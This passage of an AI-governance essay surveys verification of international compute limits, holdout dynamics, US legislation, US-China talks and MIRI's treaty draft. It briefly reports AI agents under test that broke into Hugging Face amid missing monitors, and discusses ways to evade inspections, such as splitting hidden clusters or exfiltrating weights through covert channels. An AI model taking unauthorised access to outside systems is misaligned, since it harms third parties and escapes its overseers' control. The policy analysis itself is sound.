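All these comparisons with dangerous industries may overstate how unusual AI is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can have the technology, partly because restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

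On this view, comparing AI with weapons misleads governments into treating capability itself as the danger, although the harm usually depends on how people use it. The comparison also wrongly encourages secrecy and restrictions on a technology that mostly does ordinary work. Hatz finds that scholars generally reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many uses, though some apply it to military AI.

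OpenAI gave some support to this view in its November 2025 recommendations. It observed that daily life had changed little after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a computer converses like a person, and that there was an immense gap between what AI could do and how most people used it. It recommended light regulation of existing AI and a wider effort to build resilience, modelled on the software, standards and emergency teams that keep the internet tolerably safe.

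Slow adoption by the public offers little protection against accidents inside a lab. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under test, and Hugging Face did not need to adopt them to be harmed. AI companies are also quick to use their own models in research, so adoption is fastest in the part of the economy where recursive self-improvement might begin. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the incident had ordinary causes, such as missing monitors and ignored alarms, and that better engineering would have prevented it. They would be right about that incident, but that doesn't show the same methods would contain a system far more capable than its overseers.

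An agreement can allow for the chance that they are right about AI in general. If its strict duties apply only to frontier developers and the most dangerous work, most companies and users would notice little, and an unnecessary pause would delay a few labs by some months. OpenAI's 2023 proposal exempted models below a high threshold from licences and audits. The burden would grow if governments kept lowering the threshold or used safety as a reason to protect the leading firms, so the parties should have to renew each restriction with fresh evidence that it is still needed.

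## Checking limits on AI development

Before the parties renew a restriction, they will want evidence that everyone has kept it. Some parts of AI development are much easier to observe than others. A few companies make the advanced chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a large data centre needs conspicuous cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. A training run is harder to observe because it happens inside those chips, and a finished model's weights are easy to hide because they fit on a few disks. Staff know most of what happens, but they work for the party being checked.

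The evidence is also scattered. Chipmakers know who bought their chips, cloud companies know how many hours each customer used them, utilities know how much power a building draws, and any government with satellites can look for the building.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four parts. Each party first declares its large collections of chips and what it has used them for. Inspectors then have to establish whether:

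1. the declared work took place as described
2. that work followed the rules
3. the declared data centres did any other large job
4. anyone has a data centre that they did not declare

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will probably choose the weakest. Strict monitoring of declared sites is therefore worth little if nobody looks for undeclared ones. The main methods cover different parts of the problem:

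| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that don't reach their declared site | Chips sold before the registry began | Possible now if chipmakers cooperate |
| Satellite images and power data | Data centres above about 10 MW | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Already in use |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips, tampering, hidden rooms | Software, and sites nobody suspects | Long practised in nuclear plants |
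| Training records and partial reruns | False accounts of a declared run | Other work on the same chips, and some forgeries | Needs research |
| Power sensors and network taps | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Work small enough to fit within the margin of error | Designs, but no proven system |
| Metering inside chips | How much computing each chip has done | Older chips and successful tampering | Years away |
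| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that enough staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Possible now |

Baker and colleagues consider six of these approaches strong enough to form separate "layers" of verification: security features in chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Ideally each layer could expose a breach by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. The researchers treat satellite images as a useful supplement, because a determined state could hide a data centre underground or inside another kind of building.

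### Finding the data centres

Suppose the parties ban training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would start to cover a developer. A chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of capacity, completes 4 × 10^14. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so a developer would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 MW.

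Satellites can find a site that large if nobody has disguised it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that detection is reliable down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and much harder below that. Data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a fairly small building but needs a cooling plant normally found on much larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The 10 MW figure comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

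Power records become less useful at about the same size. Researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to investigate one by one. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those.

A developer that cheats can also make a training run easier to hide by slowing it down. Over 300 days, the same run would need only about 9,600 chips, and the developer could divide them among several buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

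### Tracking the chips

Chips are easiest to track when they are new. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines used to print chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to be technically sufficient today, but they leave aside whether the companies and governments involved would agree to it.

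Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million chips might still be unaccounted for, enough for about 35 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. Many of those chips probably belong to small, honest buyers, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on the number of hidden chips than to an estimate of it.

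Once inspectors know where the chips should be, they can visit and count them. Some of their tools would come from the IAEA. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) matches the agency's methods to AI one by one. These methods include cameras that reveal tampering and checks of a building's design during construction, which make it harder to add a secret room. But counting chips doesn't tell inspectors what the chips are computing.

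### Proving what the chips did

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training runs afterward. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each run to prove how it produced those weights. Inspectors would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could train a model on untracked chips.

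An inspector could check a developer's record of a training run by repeating only part of it. The inspector would pick a stretch at random, start from the weights recorded at its beginning, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether the result roughly matched the weights recorded at its end. But a developer might forge records that pass this test for a run that never took place. Researchers have designed further tests for such forgeries, though Baker and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved.

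A successful rerun also doesn't show what else the chips did. Inspectors could attach power meters and compare the readings with what the declared work should have used. But if a company ran a million chips and inspectors could account for their work only to within 3%, the 30,000 chips left unaccounted for could complete a forbidden run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Baker and colleagues accept that such external methods suit an agreement only if it can tolerate a small share of unexplained computing.

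Another approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every connection between the data centre and the outside world and compute hashes of all the data that passed through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and ask the company to produce the original data inside a secure facility, which would check that the data matched the hashes and that the declared work had produced it.

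Random checks work well even when the volume of data is enormous. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one record in every thousand were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record 96% of the time, regardless of the total number of records.

The device wouldn't stop a secret training run, but it would make it hard to take the finished model out through the network. If a cheat found a hidden channel that carried 1,000 bytes a second, sending out two terabytes of model weights would take more than 60 years, but sending a page describing a new training method would take a few seconds. The device would therefore protect a limit on models much better than a limit on research. It also depends on guards and cameras to stop anyone from adding another cable or carrying out a disk.

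Metering inside the chip would be more direct. H100 chips already count their operations, but their makers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to put about 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip, which would use up an allowance as the chip worked. They would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors, so the main obstacle is security. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for protecting data during computation. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

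### Asking the staff

People are the least technical source of evidence and one of the quickest to use. Inspectors could privately show employees some of their company's declarations and ask whether they were true. If inspectors met staff regularly, a meeting would not identify anyone as an informer. OpenAI named 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a breach to inspectors, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would report it.

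With 30 people, the chance of a report falls to 26%, and a cheat would choose the most loyal people. A government that treated such reports as treason could reduce the chance much further. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers that a large project needs, so this method may become less effective as recursive self-improvement gets closer. Cheating on the other checks would still require accomplices, such as engineers to alter a chip's design or builders to hide a data centre, and any of them might reveal it.

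Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that evidence from staff is too unreliable to support an agreement on its own. But a whistleblower programme needs no new hardware, so postponing it until the technical methods are ready would be a mistake.

### Inspections that protect secrets

Inspectors may learn more than whether a party has complied, which is why states have often refused them. In AI the main fear would be that they could copy a lab's weights. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. It would work as follows:

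1. Equipment in the lab's own data centre produces a fingerprint of the code, data and weights it uses.
2. The lab later sends the originals to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints.
4. The same computers run the inspectors' tests, which the lab can't see.
5. Only the result, such as a pass or a fail, leaves the building.

A neutral data centre could, for example, measure the perplexity of every lab's models on the same secret text without showing anyone the models. As a small precedent, the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy non-profit. But protecting a test between cooperating partners is much easier than protecting one against a rival state's intelligence service.

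Each side would also have to worry about the inspection equipment. A network tap could secretly spy, and a chip designed to stop working when its owner breaks the rules could be sabotaged by whoever controls the shutoff. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs and having each side take apart a random sample of the devices. They would also require several parties to approve any shutdown.

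Declaring where data centres are could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections expose less. Doing so costs little now but would be expensive once the data centres are built.

### How a fixed limit decays

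Better algorithms would weaken a fixed compute limit every year, even if the parties enforced it perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves between twofold and sixfold a year. The table shows what it would take to match the abilities of a model trained today with 10^26 operations, assuming a 100-day training run on the same kind of chip.

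| | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| After two years, at twofold a year | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7,200 | 10 MW |
| After two years, at threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| After two years, at sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1.1 MW |

Even at the slowest rate of improvement, the project would shrink after two years to about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. With threefold or sixfold improvement, the developer could stay far below the legal limit and would be hard to find even if the parties lowered that limit.

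These rates are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of computing and found that their abilities improved by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower decay under an agreement. It attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. If so, small, secret projects would gain less than average, and efficiency might improve more slowly while a limit kept training runs at a constant size.

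It is hard to set a limit that is both easy to check and leaves a wide safety margin. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A run at the highest limit would take about 290,000 chips for 100 days, which would be very hard to hide, but that limit would allow models trained with ten times the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A run at the lowest limit would take only about 290 chips for the same period, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that proposes it, would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s.

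Baker and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on computing probably can't block a given AI ability forever. Verification would instead give states time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. States could gain more time by limiting chip production and perhaps the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher warns that some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable. Searching researchers' notes for forbidden ideas would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

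Growing stockpiles of chips create a similar problem. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries that keep acquiring computing power. The more they have, the sooner a country that cheats can reach the level at which the leader stopped, which leaves others less time to respond. In one example, the countries can sustain the pause through month 18.9, but that figure depends on the example's assumptions and isn't a forecast. The trend toward shorter response times is more credible, and it gives the parties a second reason, besides faster research, to make inspections more frequent over time. Gan also finds that a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests, because followers learn partly from the leader and have less to copy as they catch up.

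### Computing after training

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute to run it (inference), either letting it reason for longer or having it generate many answers and selecting the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a system using such methods might need only 10^24 training operations to match one that needed 10^26 without them. It also finds that existing compute thresholds all count training compute and impose no duties on inference.

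*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, though many of the techniques stop helping after a point. It suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models further trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would close the most obvious loophole, but it would also apply to many more developers.

Limiting inference would be harder, because a data centre that answers customers' questions uses the same chips as one running thousands of automated AI researchers. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy. But nobody has properly tested it against an operator trying to deceive it, and telling training from inference doesn't reveal what the inference is for. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if a catastrophically dangerous model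 already existed, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it. A limit on creating such a model is therefore much easier to check than a limit on using it.

### Checks between labs

Compliance is much easier to verify between two American labs than between two rival governments. The hardest case for Baker and colleagues is a government directing the chip designer, the cloud company and the developer to deceive inspectors together. A lab in California would struggle to coordinate that deception. An auditor can usually trust a chipmaker's sales records and a cloud company's bills, and a lab that falsified its accounts would risk prosecution.

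An embedded evaluator could take the chip-hours on the cloud company's bill, subtract those used by the jobs in the lab's logs, and ask the lab about the rest. This works less well for Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so evaluators there would need meters and physical counts. Each lab could also send the evaluator a digital fingerprint of its logs every day. If the lab later changed a log, it would no longer match the fingerprint, but a fingerprint can't show that the lab recorded every job in the first place.

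Evaluators inside a lab can also check whether it keeps promises that outsiders can't verify. They could tell from logs whether Anthropic had used a new model for research during its 14-day wait, or whether OpenAI had switched on its chain-of-thought monitors during a test. Outsiders couldn't learn these things from satellites or a chip registry. Similar checks between governments are hard to imagine, since the United States is very unlikely to give a Chinese official the kind of access to OpenAI that an employee has.

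That access also puts trade secrets at risk. An evaluator who reports only whether a lab complied will still remember what else they saw, and might later join a competitor. Long bans on working for rivals would help, but would make it harder to recruit good evaluators. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do some of this work, because operators could erase the auditors' memory afterwards. It is unclear when such auditors would be reliable enough, and relying on AI would be awkward in an agreement about AI models that nobody fully trusts.

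Labs could start checking one another almost immediately, but outsiders still rely mainly on the companies' own figures. Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of verifying developers' claims about how much computing they had used.

### What could be ready, and when

| Limit | Can outsiders check it today? | Estimated time |
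|---|---|---|
| Very large data centres | Mostly, unless someone has hidden them | None needed |
| Supply of new AI chips | Yes, if chipmakers and their governments cooperate | None for the technology |
| Rules for work in declared data centres | No, beyond what staff reveal | A few years of serious effort |
| Rules enforced by meters inside chips | No | 5.5 to 8 years |
| Limits on AI research | Only in part | No firm estimate |
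| Small hidden clusters, or copies of a dangerous model | No | Perhaps never |

The estimate of a few years comes from Harack and colleagues. In July 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They thought engineers might build and deploy devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work. Almost a year later, Cankaya and colleagues were still at the design stage, and estimated that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Both estimates depend on governments or labs paying for the work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect determined cheats to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

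Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would fall about 400-fold in five and a half years, the shortest total in that estimate. The original example would then need about 70 chips instead of 29,000. Meters could still help to supervise the most advanced models of that time, but they would come too late to protect a limit based on today's models.

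Inspectors may never be able to check some rules. They can't tell whether a researcher remembers a better training method, and a few dozen chips in an ordinary office give them little to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether better detection methods could find such small sites or whether physics makes them undetectable. Harack and colleagues expect verification of detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years, largely because armed forces won't let rivals examine the weapons. A limit on a model's capabilities could also be no more reliable than the tests used to measure them.

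The parties could start a chip registry and a protected channel for whistleblowers before they agree on a limit. Starting the registry early matters because any chip that disappears before registration begins will be harder to find later.

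## Bringing in governments, rival states and firms that refuse

A pact to slow down together would ease the competitive pressure between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they would still feel it from holdouts, meaning developers or states that can build frontier AI and stay outside the agreement. A holdout could win the three labs' customers, hire their impatient researchers and catch up. Senior employees of several labs described this competitive pressure in their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

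### How long a joint slowdown could last

Suppose the members are G months ahead of the nearest holdout. During the slowdown they work at a fraction s of their normal pace, while the holdout works at a fraction h of that pace. The holdout catches up after

T = G ÷ (h − s) months.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. The estimates cover different sets of models, and both are about a year old, so the table uses a range of leads.

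| Lead | Members stop, holdout at normal pace | Members at half pace, holdout at normal pace | Members stop, holdout at 70% | Members at half pace, holdout at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 4 months | 15 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 10 months | 35 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 20 months | 70 months |

If the holdout keeps up its normal pace, the members can gain only as much extra time as their lead. With a seven-month lead, they can stop for seven months or work at half pace for fourteen, and either way safety researchers get seven extra months. Amodei hoped for one or two extra years, which would require a lead that long or a holdout that also slowed down.

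A holdout might well slow down as it caught up, because it would have less to copy, as in Gan's model of a pause. But it could speed up if the members' researchers and investors moved to it. At one and a half times the normal pace, it would close a seven-month gap in less than five months.

The calculation compares released models, but labs use more capable ones internally, so the real lead is longer. If somebody steals the weights, that lead disappears in hours. A holdout that builds a model as good as the members' best may still lack the chips to run many copies. Even if a holdout catches up, the slowdown may be worth the lost lead if the members spend seven months developing monitoring tools that everyone can use.

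The nearest holdout may also be American. Meta and SpaceXAI have not joined the talks on a standards body, and American labs have only short leads over one another. Members would therefore have to worry about rivals at home before worrying about China.

### Ways to widen the agreement

| Method | Whom it could reach | Main weakness | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Every developer in the United States | The president opposes new rules | Congress has passed no bill |
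| State laws | Developers doing business in those states | States lack secret information and expert testers | California, New York and Illinois have laws |
| Conditions on chips and cloud access | Foreign developers too | China is building its own chips | Controls exist, but don't reward safety |
| Purchasing rules | Anyone who wants to sell to careful buyers | Internal research needs no buyer | Proposed |
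| Access to models for those who join | States and firms without their own | Free models are only months behind | Proposed |

### Federal and state law

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the American bills. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, first circulated a 269-page draft of a broader AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, and fined labs up to $1 million a day for each violation. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

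The bill's strongest clause would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If the secretary issued such orders to every lab with a comparable model, the labs would all stop without agreeing to anything, which would largely avoid the competition-law problem. But the secretary would have to find that the danger was imminent, so the clause suits an emergency better than a gradual slowdown.

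According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan was rewriting the bill by 1 December and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce this one.

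In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, discussed a different bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would impose a duty of care on developers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), published in mid-September. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, though it was unclear what would count as reasonable. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the company's products. The negotiators also considered a role for federal courts when the government wants to block an unsafe model.

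Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In November, Cruz hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. As of early December, the senators are not known to have introduced a bill.

The November elections improved the prospects for legislation, but Democrats still won't have enough seats to override a veto on their own. From January, they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to help. Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.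 The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also describes passing legislation as difficult.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went much further in September, introducing a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring report that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without permission. Models have arguably done both already, so the bill's scope would depend heavily on whether a model must meet all of the criteria or only some.

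State laws could set minimum safety standards in the meantime. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, used the term "reverse federalism" for states passing similar laws until they amount to a national standard. California requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks, New York adopted a similar law, and Illinois added independent verification. These laws apply to Meta and SpaceXAI as well as OpenAI, and they don't need Trump's signature. States may also act faster than Congress, as Lau and colleagues expect, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

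Lehane argues that states should leave national security risks and highly technical tests to federal experts. He has a point about expertise, but a single set of rules would also be more convenient for his company. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it would support overriding state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would consider such a trade but sees dangers. Federal officials might not enforce the law, and Congress might water it down and never return to the subject, leaving states unable to act. Overriding only the less strict state laws, as Trahan now proposes, would avoid the worst of these dangers.

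### Chips, purchasing and rewards

A Chinese lab that sells nothing in California can ignore the state's laws, but it still needs chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. According to Lau and colleagues, the department had earlier approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. That would be enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, each using about 29,000 chips for 100 days. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

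The present controls aim to keep China behind, so a Chinese lab can't earn more chips by accepting inspections. Members of Congress from both parties want to add further restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese users. These restrictions could lengthen the lead in the calculation above and give a slowdown more time, but they would also remove the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in return for joining. Licensing chips only to data centres that accept a registry and inspections would keep that offer open.

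The offer may lose value over time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

A group of chip-producing and chip-buying countries could set common conditions. In November the United States and nine other governments, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which calls the protection of AI supply chains a "shared endeavour". The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The reported text sets no safety conditions for buyers. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to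 TSMC and ASML, did not sign, so the group does not yet control the two most important points in the supply chain.

Purchasing rules are easier to introduce, because a government can start with its own contracts. OpenAI's June policy blueprint proposed restricting the adoption of unevaluated frontier systems. If public agencies, banks and hospitals bought only from developers with a current audit, a holdout would lose part of what it gained by refusing to join. The rule would have little effect on a lab that used its best model only for research, or on anyone running an open-weight model privately.

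Altman has also proposed rewarding those who cooperate. In the Financial Times, as Lehane recounts, he described a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. OpenAI's 2023 proposal included no such reward. But a country that refused could still download an open-weight model only a few months behind the frontier, and China, with its own labs, would gain even less from joining. The forum would probably appeal most to countries that couldn't build frontier AI themselves, and it would bring American labs new customers.

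### Trump, Xi and the November talks

Donald Trump rejects a slowdown in advanced AI. In September he attacked the labs' attempts to limit its development, according to Business Today, and the accord he signed with them that month is voluntary. Yet his administration has opened talks with China about some of the dangers the labs describe.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, in exchanges that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as reported by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry also gave November as the date of the next round and confirmed that the two countries would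 set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

It isn't clear that the November round took place. Bessent said around 10 November that the government had established the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He still spoke of exchanging testing practices as something he expected to happen. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's account of that trip doesn't mention a separate session of the dialogue, and no report of one is known as of early December.

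Bessent said the two presidents agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is unclear how either side could verify the other's compliance, and the new commitment does not limit what labs may build.

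The incident channel would be more directly useful to a safety agreement. The technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. The FRONTIER Act would create the American half of that system.

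Governments can't use a hotline to explain an AI incident until the developer's own monitoring has identified it. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, American officials could not have told Beijing during those nine days that the attack was an accident.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most current relations allow. He says China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

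### What China says it wants

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Xinhua. The article also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries oppose the American rule on renting chips.

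China had combined these positions before. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to stay under human control and for developers to test systems according to their risk. It also opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai.

These statements allow for shared tests and incident warnings, but none proposes a slowdown or a cap on capability. China would probably see a limit as unfair if the United States kept restricting its access to chips, so the disputes over AI limits and chips are likely to be settled together or not at all. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI, days after its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures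 over chips.

### Burnham's plan for the G20

In January 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Russia. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at their Manchester summit in November 2027, the Associated Press reported. He said AI had reached a "tipping point" and that humans had to remain in control of it.

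The G20 has the advantage of already including the two main rivals. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so a treaty would need separate signatures and national approval. Trump could block any wording that implied a slowdown. Taiwan is not a member, although a registry of new chips would depend on its factories.

At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given level of performance will fall by nearly two-thirds in the year before the summit. Burnham would have a better chance with a narrow agreement on incident warnings, common tests and the three red lines in the Dumfries House Principles than with a ceiling on capability. A narrow agreement could still include a body with the power to propose limits later.

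### A complete treaty design

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The team's 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join.

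The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 and let inspectors monitor them. Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10^23 operations. These limits are very strict, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing AI that is safe.

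Groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be housed in declared, monitored buildings. Sixteen chips at 40% of capacity would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations, so anyone cheating would have to link many small sites or hide a larger one. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

States would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The ban would cover much work on better training algorithms. A technical body would revise the rules as methods changed.

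The parties would share intelligence and could demand inspections of suspicious sites. If any state, member or not, continued a dangerous project, the others could take "protective actions". These would begin with milder measures, such as trade restrictions, and could escalate to sabotage or force against the project.

A state could withdraw after twelve months' notice, during which it would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build a forbidden system after leaving. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and no such proof, which let North Korea announce its departure while it still had the means to make a bomb. A state that could not build a forbidden system after leaving would gain little by withdrawing, so the commitment would be more permanent than the right to withdraw suggests.

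### Objections to the draft

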